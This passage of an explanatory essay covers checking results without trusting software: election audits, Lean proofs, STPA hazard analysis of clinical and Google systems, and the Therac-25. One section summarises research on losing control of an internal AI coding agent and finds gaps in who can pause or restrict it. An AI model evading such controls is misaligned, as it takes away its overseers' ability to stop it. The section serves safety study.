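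But some voters complained that they had chosen a candidate and then found the choice missing from the summary screen. They may have touched the screen too lightly, or the machine may have lost their choice. Nobody could check afterward, because the only record of what these voters did came from the machines under suspicion. According to SAIT Laboratory's *GAO Final Report Affirms the SAIT Report* (2008), a House committee voted to dismiss the challenge on 13 February 2008, more than halfway through the two-year term.

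### Software independence

A few months before that election, *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) had named the property that Sarasota's machines lacked. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected software fault, whether a programmer's mistake or deliberate tampering, cannot cause an undetectable error in the outcome. The software in such a system can still report the wrong winner, but people must have some way to find out.

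*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the voting software with his own. He could have changed the winner on Sarasota's touch screens without much fear of detection. If voters instead mark paper ballots by hand and feed them into a scanner, he can make the scanner report any result he likes, but people can still count the ballots. Sarasota's machines therefore fail this test even if the reviewers were right that the software worked.

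A system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without rerunning the election. Rivest and Wack consider a touch-screen machine that prints each vote for the voter to check. If the law lets officials count the printouts as ballots, they can recover the right result. If the printouts can only show that something went wrong, the system is weakly software-independent, and officials may have to rerun the election.

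Tests of the machines don't provide the same protection, and Rivest's advice is to "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Rivest and Wack mention a voting system that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be held again. They doubt that the usual test votes on election day would have caught this. Checking that a machine runs the certified software, as GAO did, doesn't show that the certified software is free of errors.

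Software independence would not have prevented a confusing ballot. A voter who overlooked the House race on the screen would have received a printout with no vote for the House, and might have overlooked the omission there too. Rivest explicitly excludes such problems from the definition, because there is no correct outcome to compare with until voters have indicated their choices. A paper record in Sarasota would have answered the narrower question of whether the machines had counted the choices that voters confirmed. The reviewers spent hundreds of hours trying to answer that question from the source code.

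### How a few hundred ballots can confirm an election

Paper ballots offer little protection if nobody looks at them, but counting all of them by hand is slow. A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample instead, and moves to a full hand count only if the sample doesn't provide strong evidence for the reported winner. Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome before it becomes final. If the reported outcome is wrong, an audit with a 5% risk limit has at least a 95% chance of correcting it. The chance that a result that passes the audit is wrong is not necessarily 5%, because it also depends on how often reported winners are wrong, which may be very rarely.

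*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) introduced what Stark calls the simplest and most widely tried method. Auditors draw a ballot at random, read it by eye, put it back and draw again. After each ballot, they compare the possibility that the reported result is right with the possibility that the race was a tie. They use a tie because it is the wrong outcome hardest to distinguish from the reported one.

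Suppose a candidate has reportedly won by 55% to 45%. Write *p* for the winner's reported share, *n* for the number of ballots drawn so far, and *k* for how many of them are votes for the reported winner. The auditors calculate

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ (½)ⁿ

This ratio is how many times more probable the sampled ballots are if the report is right than if the race was tied. In *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020) state that the audit stops and confirms the winner once the ratio reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

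With these numbers, each vote for the reported winner multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. The first five ballots might go like this:

| Ballot | Vote for | Multiply by | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported winner | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Reported winner | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | Reported loser | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| 4 | Reported winner | 1.1 | 1.20 |
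| 5 | Reported loser | 0.9 | 1.08 |

Five ballots provide almost no evidence, but if the auditors have examined 600 ballots and 330 of them are for the reported winner, the ratio is 20.2 and they can stop.

We can see why 20 is high enough by imagining a gambler who starts with £1. Before each draw, he bets a tenth of his money at even odds that the ballot will be for the reported winner, so his money rises and falls exactly as the ratio does. If the race was tied, his bets are fair, and on average he neither gains nor loses. Since he can never go into debt, a chance above 1 in 20 of ever reaching £20 would put him ahead on average, so his chance is at most 1 in 20. An audit of a tied race therefore has at most a 5% chance of confirming the reported winner. If the reported winner actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

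We can also work out how many ballots the audit should take when the reported result is accurate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. The natural logarithm of the ratio starts at 0 and has to reach ln 20, about 2.996. Each ballot adds, on average,

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.00501

Dividing 2.996 by 0.00501 gives 598. The last ballot usually takes the ratio slightly past 20, so the true average is a little higher, but 600 is a good estimate. An unlucky audit can take much longer.

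The size of the electorate doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. About 600 ballots are enough on average whether 50,000 people voted or 5 million. The margin matters far more, and halving it roughly quadruples the work:

| Reported result | Average ballots needed at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 150 |
| 55% to 45% | 600 |
| 52% to 48% | 3,700 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 60,000 |

For Buchanan's margin of 369 votes out of 238,249, the same formula gives about 2.5 million draws, more than ten times the number of ballots, so officials would do better to count every ballot by hand. Most large elections are not so close. Lindeman and colleagues found that the median expected sample was 307 ballots across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008.

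In practice, auditors fetch ballots in batches instead of one at a time. Zagórski and colleagues show that checking BRAVO's rule only at the end of each batch wastes evidence. For the state margins of the 2016 presidential election, a first batch with a 90% chance of finishing the audit needed about half as many ballots under their own rule as under BRAVO's used this way. Officials can save more by comparing individual ballots or subtotals with the machine's records, though Lindeman and colleagues note that this demands a lot of the voting system.

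### What the audit still depends on

People can trust an audited election result without trusting the scanner that first counted the votes, but they still need to trust the paper record, the people who kept it safe, the random draw and the auditors.

The paper ballot has to show what voters chose, which is easiest to ensure when they mark it themselves. If a machine prints the ballot, faulty software can print the wrong name, and the audit will confirm the wrong result unless voters notice. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check such printouts and are unlikely to spot altered votes. Rivest and Wack point out that blind voters may need software to read the printout back to them, so a system can be software-independent for most voters but not for them.

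Someone must also keep the ballots safe until the audit, because anyone who can swap the contents of a box can make the paper agree with a false count. As one precaution, Jamroga and colleagues describe photographing the seal on each box at the polling place and comparing the photograph with the seal when the box arrives for counting. If someone has disturbed the seal, officials question everyone who had custody of the box and examine its ballots for forgery.

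A ballot-polling audit has to give every ballot the same chance of being drawn, which Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020) describe as its only requirement. To do this, auditors need a list of every box and how many ballots it holds. If they take the list from the voting software and the software has left out a box, they will never draw a ballot from that box. Making the list without relying on the voting system can be difficult, as Verified Voting (2020) notes in its report on a pilot audit in Orange County, California.

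Auditors may use software for the draw and the calculation, too. Jamroga and colleagues accept this because, if the inputs and the intended function are public, anyone can write their own version of the program and compare the answers. The calculation above is simple enough for a pocket calculator. Voting software is different because much of its input is secret, so an observer can't ask every voter what they chose and repeat the count.

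Paper ballots don't protect against errors in all election software. Rivest gives the example of a poll book, the list of who has voted, that is kept only electronically. If it is wrong, auditors may not be able to tell whether the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. They could recount every ballot correctly and still include some that no eligible voter cast.

### Gaps in the definition

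Version 2.0 of the US voting system guidelines, from 2021, adopts the principle for hardware as well as software. When Jamroga and colleagues tried to write the original definition in mathematical terms, they found that it left out several things that matter.

Read literally, the definition allows a system that rejects every result. Such a system would never let an error go undetected, but it would be useless because it would reject correct results too. The definition also doesn't specify how likely detection must be. Jamroga and colleagues imagine an audit that compares a single random paper ballot with its scanned image. If an attacker has altered 2% of the images, the audit has a 2% chance of detecting the change. The audit satisfies the original wording, though Rivest says elsewhere in his article that detection should be sufficiently probable.

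To deal with both problems, they measure two kinds of error: ε, the highest chance of rejecting a correct outcome, and δ, the highest chance of accepting a wrong one. Ignoring the evidence and rejecting results on the toss of a biased coin can make either number arbitrarily small, but the two always add up to 1. A system that uses its evidence must therefore get the sum below 1. With trustworthy paper ballots, a risk-limiting audit at 5% has a δ of at most 0.05. Its ε is 0 because it never overturns a correct result, though it sometimes leads to an unnecessary hand count. An automatic and accurate full recount reduces both to 0.

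Software independence also doesn't require that the public be able to detect errors. In one example, voters scan their paper ballots and drop them in a box. A single official then counts the paper in private and announces the result if it matches the scanner's total. The system is software-independent, because the official would notice a faulty scanner. But if the official lies, the public has no way to know. The definition allows this because it assumes that everything except the software behaves as it should.

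Detecting a false result also depends on which checks are available. A system may be software-independent if auditors can run an expensive forensic test, but this won't help if the law forbids the test or nobody can pay for it. Software independence also doesn't mean that anyone has checked a particular election. Paper ballots locked in a warehouse make a false result detectable in principle, even if no one ever examines them.

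### Conditions for checking a result from outside

These details suggest that people can trust a result without trusting the software behind it only if they can check the result against something the software could not have quietly altered. Sarasota's machines did not allow this, because every copy of a vote came from the machine that might have lost it.

The check should also take less effort than doing the work again, or people will tend to skip it. A sample of 600 ballots easily meets this condition. A full recount meets it poorly, but society accepts recounts in close elections because they are rare and the stakes are high. A company that has to repeat every piece of work to check its software has little reason to use the software.

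An error also has to be found in time to correct it. An audit in the week after an election can stop the wrong person from taking office, but a 15-month investigation would finish too late. Finally, someone needs the means and authority to correct the result. The full hand count is valuable partly because its result can replace the machine's. Without such a remedy, an audit might only show that the reported winner is doubtful, and leave a court or legislature to decide what to do.

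None of these conditions concerns how the software works. An election can therefore use a scanner whose code is secret or too complicated to verify, and people can still have good grounds to accept the winner. This fits Kroll's view that a system's opacity need not prevent us from judging whether it is fit for its purpose, but it also shows how much has to be in place outside the software.

### Proofs, risk scores and advice

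Of the things AI systems produce, mathematical proofs come closest to meeting these conditions. A language model can write a convincing proof with a subtle mistake that a human referee may take months to find. But a mathematician can ask for the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where the statement of the theorem and every step must follow exact rules. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step is valid. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter who or what produced it, or how.

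Checking the proof usually takes much less work than finding it, and anyone can run the check before relying on the theorem. If the check fails, the mathematician can reject the proof and loses little but time. The kernel is also software, but it is small, its rules are public, and other people can write their own versions and run the same proof through them. Jamroga and colleagues give the same justification for trusting the software in an election audit.

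In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, many of them with Lean proofs. Other mathematicians can check those proofs without having access to the model or having to decide whether it is honest, but they have to read and judge the arguments in the remaining manuscripts themselves.

Even with a Lean proof, someone must confirm that the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It can be stated as the claim that, for every number *N*, there are two such primes larger than *N*. If the formal version accidentally leaves out "larger than *N*", then 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every *N*, and the proof takes one line. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, but the conjecture would still be unproved. The formal statement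 is like a machine-printed ballot, which is good evidence only if a person has read it. A mathematician has an advantage over the voter because the statement may take a page when the proof takes hundreds, but she also has to check any definitions elsewhere that the statement relies on.

The hospital's risk score meets few of the conditions. The hospital can check independently whether a patient is about to deteriorate only by having a doctor examine the patient or by waiting to see what happens. If doctors examine everyone, they repeat the work that the hospital bought the software to reduce. If the hospital waits, the evidence comes too late for that patient. It may also be misleading, because treatment can prevent deterioration that the score correctly predicted, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

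Sampling helps less here than in an election. Suppose the hospital gives 1,000 patients a low score in a month, and 10 of them are seriously ill. If doctors examine 100 of the 1,000 at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, which might be enough to start an investigation. But on average they will find only one and miss the other nine. A small sample can confirm an election result for everybody because there is only one outcome, whereas each patient's score is a separate result. Sampling the scores can therefore show that the software is unreliable without protecting most of the patients it fails.

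An organisation can sometimes change a task so that more of it can be checked. For example, a tool that summarises patient notes could link each sentence to the entry it came from, so that a doctor could verify in a few seconds that the notes mention a penicillin allergy. The links wouldn't help her if the summary left the allergy out. She would have to read the full notes to discover the omission, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing.

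Open-ended advice is even harder to check. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job to care for her father. There is no record of the right answer, and if she could easily judge the advice, she might not have needed to ask. She may not find out for years whether quitting was a mistake, and her employer may not take her back. Before she resigns, she can look up the facts that the advice relies on, such as her notice period and whether she has a right to unpaid leave.

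## How does an analyst find the points where trust is needed?

A hospital that buys software to predict illness first has to work out what could go wrong and who or what would need to catch it, whereas election officials know before anyone votes which result they have to protect. A quick list like the one for the invented ward would probably miss some of the points where trust is needed on a real ward, so safety engineers search more methodically, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA for Software Systems*, a conference talk by Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) of Google, describes it as a paper-and-pencil method that engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and medicine have used for more than ten years. Google first tried it in 2020.

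STPA is based on the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Someone or something has to keep a process within safe limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether or not anything has broken. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) explains that STPA, like any other hazard analysis, aims to find the scenarios that lead to hazards so that people can eliminate or control them. STPA differs in its theory of what causes accidents.

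Analysts use two older methods mainly to find parts that could fail. With a fault tree, an analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts, asks how each could fail, and works out what would follow. Both methods are useful when accidents come from a cracked valve or a dead battery, but they can miss an accident in which every part works as designed.

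Klein and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in Google Maps. An outside supplier sends a list of closed roads and later sends updated lists. A program compares each new list with the previous one and sends the map only the differences. Suppose 25th Street appears on the list for the first time, but the program's command to close it never takes effect. When the next list arrives, 25th Street is on both lists, so the program finds no difference and sends nothing. The map will show the street as open for as long as the closure lasts.

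The program treated the previous list as if it showed what was on the map. Klein and colleagues say that every component operated as designed. A failure mode analysis might well have found the lost command, since lost messages are a familiar kind of failure. It would have been less likely to reveal that the system never retries the command, because that results from how the working parts fit together. In the revised design, the program also receives the closures that the map is actually showing.

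### Losses, hazards and boundaries

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems and used what they learned to write a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). One of the three was an early-warning model under development at a hospital in the Netherlands. It estimates how likely a very premature infant is to have late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that develops after the first week of life, and is meant to warn physicians before they would suspect it.

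Rismani and colleagues attribute 13% of newborn deaths worldwide to sepsis. Its signs resemble those of other conditions, and by the time a blood test is positive the disease is often well advanced. Physicians therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, although the drugs can also harm infants. At the time of the study, the model was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that physicians did not use, so they analyzed how physicians would use it in simulation.

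The first step in STPA is to list the losses, which Leveson defines as unacceptable outcomes. Rismani and colleagues list five for the hospital: death or injury of an infant, wasted time, damage to the reputation of physicians or the hospital, loss of patients' privacy, and loss of quality in care or technology. Another analyst might have left out reputation or added parents' distress after a false alarm. STPA can't settle these choices, but the analyst has to write them down at the start, where others can object to them.

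The analyst next identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under bad conditions. Rismani and colleagues identify three for clinical use. The physician may misunderstand the model's output, may wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, or may diagnose sepsis too late. None of these is yet a loss, because an infant whose treatment starts late may still recover, and a colleague who notices the delay may still be able to help.

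A hazard can last a long time before it hurts anyone, but that time helps only if someone notices the hazard. In a 2024 article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Google engineers describe a significant outage in 2021 that shows why. One of Google's programs reduces the computing quota of any service that seems to be using less than its share. It received far too low a usage figure for a critical service, so it scheduled a large cut. The designers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but the system sent no warning of the cut. The cut took effect and caused the outage.

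The analyst also has to draw a boundary around what to study. PHASE recommends including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the sepsis model: one around collecting and processing data, one around building and evaluating the model, and one around physicians' use of it.

One hazard within the first boundary is that the training data may contain information that exists only because a physician already suspected sepsis. Suppose physicians at the hospital order a certain test whenever they suspect it. A model trained on records of those orders will predict sepsis well in old data, because an order often comes shortly before a diagnosis. On the ward, though, it would sound the alarm only after a physician already suspected sepsis. That would make it useless as an early warning, and checking only its accuracy on old records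 would not reveal the problem.

### Who controls what

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what constrains whom and what feedback each receives. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It takes control actions, drawn as arrows pointing down, and gets feedback, drawn as arrows pointing up. It also has a process model, its picture of what it controls. A physician's process model includes her beliefs about how ill the infant is and how far she can rely on the alarm.

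The USENIX article uses as a checklist four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way of acting on the process, a model of the process, and a way of observing its state. Google's quota program had a goal and a way of acting, but its observation of the state was false, and the engineers who could have stopped it had no way of observing the state.

The diagram for clinical use of the sepsis model has four elements: the early-warning system, the physician, the medical laboratory and the infant. The physician takes two control actions. She orders a blood culture from the laboratory, and she diagnoses and treats the infant. The early-warning system sends her an alarm when it estimates that the risk is high.

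Rismani and colleagues drew this diagram in two versions. If the physician is free to ignore the system, she is at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires her to use the system, it is above her and the alarm is a control action, because it constrains what she does. The model can have identical weights in both versions. The hospital's rule determines whether the model advises the physician or partly directs her, and therefore how much harm a wrong alarm can do before a person questions it.

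### Unsafe control actions

The third step takes each control action in turn and asks when it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for an action to be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't take an action that is needed.
- The controller takes an action that is wrong or inadequate.
- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops too soon or carries on for too long.

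Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the sepsis model. They fall under three control actions, which include the alarm:

| Control action | Not taken | Wrongly taken | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alerts the physician | No alarm when the risk is high | A false alarm, or too many alarms | The alarm comes late |
| The physician orders a blood culture | No test when the infant needs one | An unnecessary test | The test comes too early or too late |
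| The physician diagnoses and prescribes | No treatment for an infant with sepsis | Treatment based on a misreading | Treatment comes too early or too late |

The question about duration applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a course of antibiotics, which a physician could stop too soon. It makes little sense for a single blood test. The antibiotics example is not from the published summary.

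A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the way in which the action is unsafe, the action itself, the context, and the hazard that results. The context matters because few actions are unsafe everywhere. Not ordering a blood culture is the right decision for a healthy infant. Three of the actions in the table could be written out as follows, with the wording and some of the context added for illustration:

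1. The early-warning system does not alert the physician when an infant has early sepsis, so the physician diagnoses it too late.
2. The physician does not order a blood culture when an infant has early sepsis and no alarm has sounded, so she diagnoses it too late.
3. The physician prescribes antibiotics after a false alarm when the infant does not have sepsis, so the infant receives a harmful and unnecessary treatment.

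The second action is easy to overlook if an analyst studies only the model. Engineers would record a missed case as a model error and might try to make the model more accurate. But before the hospital had an alarm, the physician would have watched for sepsis herself. If she now watches less closely because she expects the system to warn her, some infants whose sepsis she would once have caught may go untreated. Rismani and colleagues make the related point that an audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and miss the harm from a clinician trusting it too much.

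### From unsafe actions to points of trust

The fourth step of STPA is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. Google's engineers look for them by working through the control loop. The controller may decide badly, or its feedback may be wrong or missing. If the controller acts, the action may not reach the process, or the process may not respond to it.

There are several reasons a physician might not get a blood culture for an infant with early sepsis. Rismani and colleagues describe a scenario in which she decides badly because she takes the absence of an alarm as a sign that the risk is low, and another in which feedback is missing or delayed, so the system doesn't warn her when it should. As a hypothetical illustration, a sensor may have slipped off the infant's foot, so that the system has been working from old readings. Or, also hypothetically,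 she may have ordered the test in another infant's record, or the laboratory may have received too little blood for the test to show anything.

The USENIX article reports that people at Google often understood feedback less well than control actions. Engineers had paid more attention to how the quota program calculated a new quota than to where it got its figures. The same mistake is possible in the sepsis project. Rismani and colleagues found that missing feedback between model developers and clinicians could lead to a model that physicians couldn't interpret. They also considered what would happen if the people preparing the data didn't consult physicians about which data to collect.

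To turn the list of scenarios into a list of points of trust, an analyst can ask of each scenario whether anyone would notice it before an infant came to harm. As with the out-of-date scores on the invented ward, staff may not notice a slipped sensor if the screen keeps showing an old, normal reading. This question and the table below, which illustrates it with the sepsis model, are additions to STPA.

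| Point of trust | A failure that nobody notices | A requirement that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The team preparing the data | The model learns from signs of physicians' own suspicions | In shadow mode, researchers measure how long before a physician's first suspicion each alarm comes |
| The sensors and data feed | The system uses old readings and stays silent | The screen shows the age of the latest reading and gives a warning when it is too old |
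| The model | It misses sepsis in infants unlike those in its training data | Each month, someone compares the alarms with confirmed cases |
| The physician | She takes silence to mean that the infant is well | Reviews of late diagnoses record whether she was waiting for an alarm |

The purpose of STPA is to produce the safety requirements in the right-hand column. The PHASE guideline stops before that final stage. It says only that requirements may be technical, institutional or regulatory, and that some may limit the harm from an unsafe action instead of preventing it.

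The quickest way to write a requirement is to state the opposite of an unsafe action. For example, the physician must order a blood culture whenever an infant has early sepsis. This requirement is correct, but it doesn't help her, because she doesn't know which infants have early sepsis. The loss scenarios lead to more useful requirements. For the slipped sensor, the analyst can require the screen to show how old its readings are, and a technician can check whether it does.

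The same scenarios help after an accident. If an infant's sepsis goes untreated, Rismani and colleagues suggest tracing the harm back through the control structure to see whether the problem lay in the data, the model or the physician's understanding of the alarm. It may lie in more than one. For instance, the training data may have included few infants of a certain kind, and the physician may not have known this. Either problem alone might have done no harm, because a physician who knew would have watched those infants more closely.

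### What changes for an opaque model

The sepsis model is one of the easier cases. Rismani and colleagues describe it as a linear regression, a formula that shows how much each measurement counts. Their second system was a program that learns by trial and error how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give a diabetic patient. Their third was a text-to-image model, which some artists use to make storyboards for videos. The four steps of STPA worked for all three systems, but the researchers had to reinterpret some of the steps.

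The boundary in the first step changed the most. People who worked with image models said they had little insight into or control over what the models had learned, so a boundary around such a model would contain almost nothing that an analyst could recommend changing. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew boundaries around the work before and after the model, where people choose data, write prompts, set filters and decide whether to publish an image. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, but making and sharing a particular storyboard was specific enough to show who could stop a false or harmful image from spreading.

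The analysis of the image models also widened the range of losses to include loss of creativity and loss of diversity. The handbook definition already allows for anything that stakeholders value, but most published examples are about death, injury and property damage.

In the second step, PHASE lets a component change its role. The two diagrams of the sepsis alarm show why. In the insulin system, the program sets doses without a person approving each one, so it is clearly a controller. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, likewise describe AI as having a dual role. People train and monitor it like any other process, but it may also make decisions that control something else.

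The third step needed the least change. Its four questions stayed the same, though the answers depended more on the social setting than on precise timing. Conventional STPA usually deals with systems whose capabilities are fixed, so the fourth step needed a new kind of loss scenario, in which a model's abilities or uses change after the safeguards are in place. For example, a developer may retrain the model, or people may start using it for something new.

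These changes let an analyst work around an opaque model, but they don't make it less opaque. STPA can show that nobody has checked whether the sepsis model learned from physicians' suspicions. To find out whether it did, someone has to test the model or examine its weights. Barrett and colleagues also say that their version of STPA doesn't address alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend.

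### A frontier developer on paper

The same kind of analysis can apply to a company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic developer of frontier AI (the most capable models) that uses an AI agent internally to write code. They asked whether people at the company could reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's actions in time to prevent serious harm.

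The analysts had no access to any company's internal records, so they based the generic company on safety frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and the law. They considered fault trees and FMEA but used neither, because people can lose control gradually without any part failing. Estimating probabilities would not have worked either, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to count.

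Carlucci and colleagues drew their main findings about governance from Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA. Engineers designed STECA for systems that exist only as descriptions. For each control in the description, the analyst asks who carries it out, what feedback that person gets, and how the controllers coordinate. Carlucci and colleagues arranged the public material into a control structure of 21 rows and found about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent.

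The public documents say quite a lot about technical safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can access, automatic monitoring and the review of its code. The questions here are mostly about quantity, for example whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code. The documents say much less about who sets the policies and who coordinates the people involved. Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

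- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries of them
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system
- reporting incidents

The second of these stands out because the law requires it, so outsiders should be able to check that someone is doing it. The gap in the first is part of a wider pattern. The documents describe four mechanisms that enforce rules, including a list of commands the agent may run, but don't specify who writes the rules. For example, a company might approve a hundred exceptions to its access policy over a year, each for a good reason. Reviewers who look at one change at a time could pass all of them without seeing how weak the policy had become.

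Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents name someone who can expand a model's use, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. An employee who sees a problem can't tell from these documents whom to ask to reduce the model's use, though she may know from working there.

All of this evidence is about documents, and Carlucci and colleagues say that the missing people may exist inside the companies without being publicly identified. Because the company is a composite, the findings also don't show which real developer has which gap. But the public still has to trust whoever is responsible for pausing a dangerous system. If outsiders don't know who that is, they can't check whether the person has the necessary authority or whether the post is filled at all.

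Published rules can also differ from what people do. Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variations in work can combine to weaken controls that are sound on paper. In one pattern, permission exceptions accumulate, and the amount of code grows while reviewers' capacity stays the same. Nobody has broken a rule, but each safeguard's margin has shrunk. The researchers recommend tracking measures such as the number and age of exceptions. They had no operational data to test whether this was happening anywhere.

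### What the diagram leaves out

STPA depends heavily on who does it. In the sepsis study, for example, Rismani and colleagues left the nurse and the parents out of the clinical diagram to keep it simple, while noting that both would probably be involved. The lead author did the analysis after speaking with two people who had built the model, and relied mainly on a published article about the model. Her co-authors reviewed the result.

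On a real ward, for example, the nurse may be the first to hear the alarm, and she may silence it or forget to pass it on. A parent may notice that the infant is feeding less than yesterday. On the invented ward, the nurse appeared in two of the five points of trust. If the diagram leaves her out, the analyst won't ask what happens when she does something too late, even if they ask the four questions carefully about everyone else.

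Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts working from the same sources would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods of this kind, which are meant to make judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. That defence is fair as long as someone shows the diagrams to the people involved in the work. A nurse who sees the sepsis diagram can point out in a few seconds that she isn't on it, which would be much harder if the analyst had kept the reasoning in her head. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

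For the same reason, the method can't guarantee completeness, although Klein and colleagues describe its output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. The four kinds of unsafe action may well cover every way a given action can go wrong, but they don't cover actions missing from the diagram. The analyst also has to think of the contexts, which are unlimited. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest more scenarios in their STPA, but they warn that this help can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't ensure full coverage.

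Some relationships are also hard to draw as control and feedback. Rismani and colleagues mention shared decisions and social influence. For example, a junior physician may doubt an alarm but order treatment anyway because a senior colleague believes it. An analyst can draw an arrow from the senior colleague to the junior one, but the arrow doesn't show how hard it is for the junior physician to disagree.

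Finally, a list of hazards doesn't show which ones matter most. STPA can be used on new systems because it doesn't require probabilities, but a hospital with 40 scenarios and money to fix ten still has to choose which ones. Klein and colleagues sort possible fixes by effort and impact. Carlucci and colleagues decided not to rank their findings, because estimates based on public documents would have looked more precise than they were.

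### Cost and evidence

STPA's supporters say it requires little work. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas (2018), claims that it needed much less time and fewer resources than traditional methods. According to the USENIX article, Google found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with "engineer-weeks of work per analysis". Klein and colleagues report that the work on road closures in Google Maps took 26 hours of engineers' time, and that a fix after launch would have taken months.

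*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an even smaller analysis, of a team that chooses training materials on generative AI for Google's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner each spent about an hour a week on it for around four months, roughly 50 hours in total. The presentation describes the result as accurate but "Not exhaustive".

These figures leave out the time it takes to learn the method. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that people struggled to learn to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Choosing the right level of detail was a major difficulty. Perhaps a bigger one was that the seven participants in the first class each modelled a completely different system, so the instructors had to learn enough about all seven to give useful advice. Only about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop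 turned up. Most people who attended liked it, but they didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems. A hospital that wanted to use the method would probably need to hire an experienced analyst or train one over several projects.

The evidence for STPA's benefits is also weaker than it appears from the numbers. Most of the evidence comes from people who invented, teach or promote the method. The months in the Google Maps example are an estimate of how long a late fix would have taken, since Google found the flaw early. And we can't tell from a count of scenarios how many would ever have caused an outage, or how many an experienced engineer would have found in the same time without STPA.

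Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on image models and concluded that STPA was more structured and better at revealing hazards that come from how a company organises its work. This is useful evidence about what each method draws attention to, but it is not a controlled comparison. The researchers favoured and adapted STPA, and they had no independent list of hazards against which to score the two methods.

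A better test would give several teams the same system and the same number of hours, with some using STPA and others using FMEA or their own judgement. Researchers would then compare each team's list with the problems that later occurred. A hospital can do a simpler version with its own incident reports. If a report describes a nurse silencing an alarm and the control structure diagram has no nurse in it, the hospital has found a mistake and can ask what else the nurse might do.

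## What do accidents show about where trust was misplaced?

STPA and similar methods predict how a system could cause harm, while accidents show how particular systems did. For each accident, we can ask what people trusted, who could have noticed the failure, and whether anyone would have found it by reading the code or the model. In one of the best-known cases, someone would have found the failure that way.

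### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened at the hospitals and at the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL).

The Therac-25 could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or it could fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target that converted the beam into X-rays. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, independent circuits that blocked the beam when the parts were in the wrong position. AECL left these out of the Therac-25, which relied on the controlling computer alone for safety, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine*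 (2015).

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She noticed the mistake and changed the letter to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if an operator finished editing within that time, part of the software missed the change. The screen showed the electron treatment she wanted, but the machine delivered the strong beam used for X-rays, with no target in its path.

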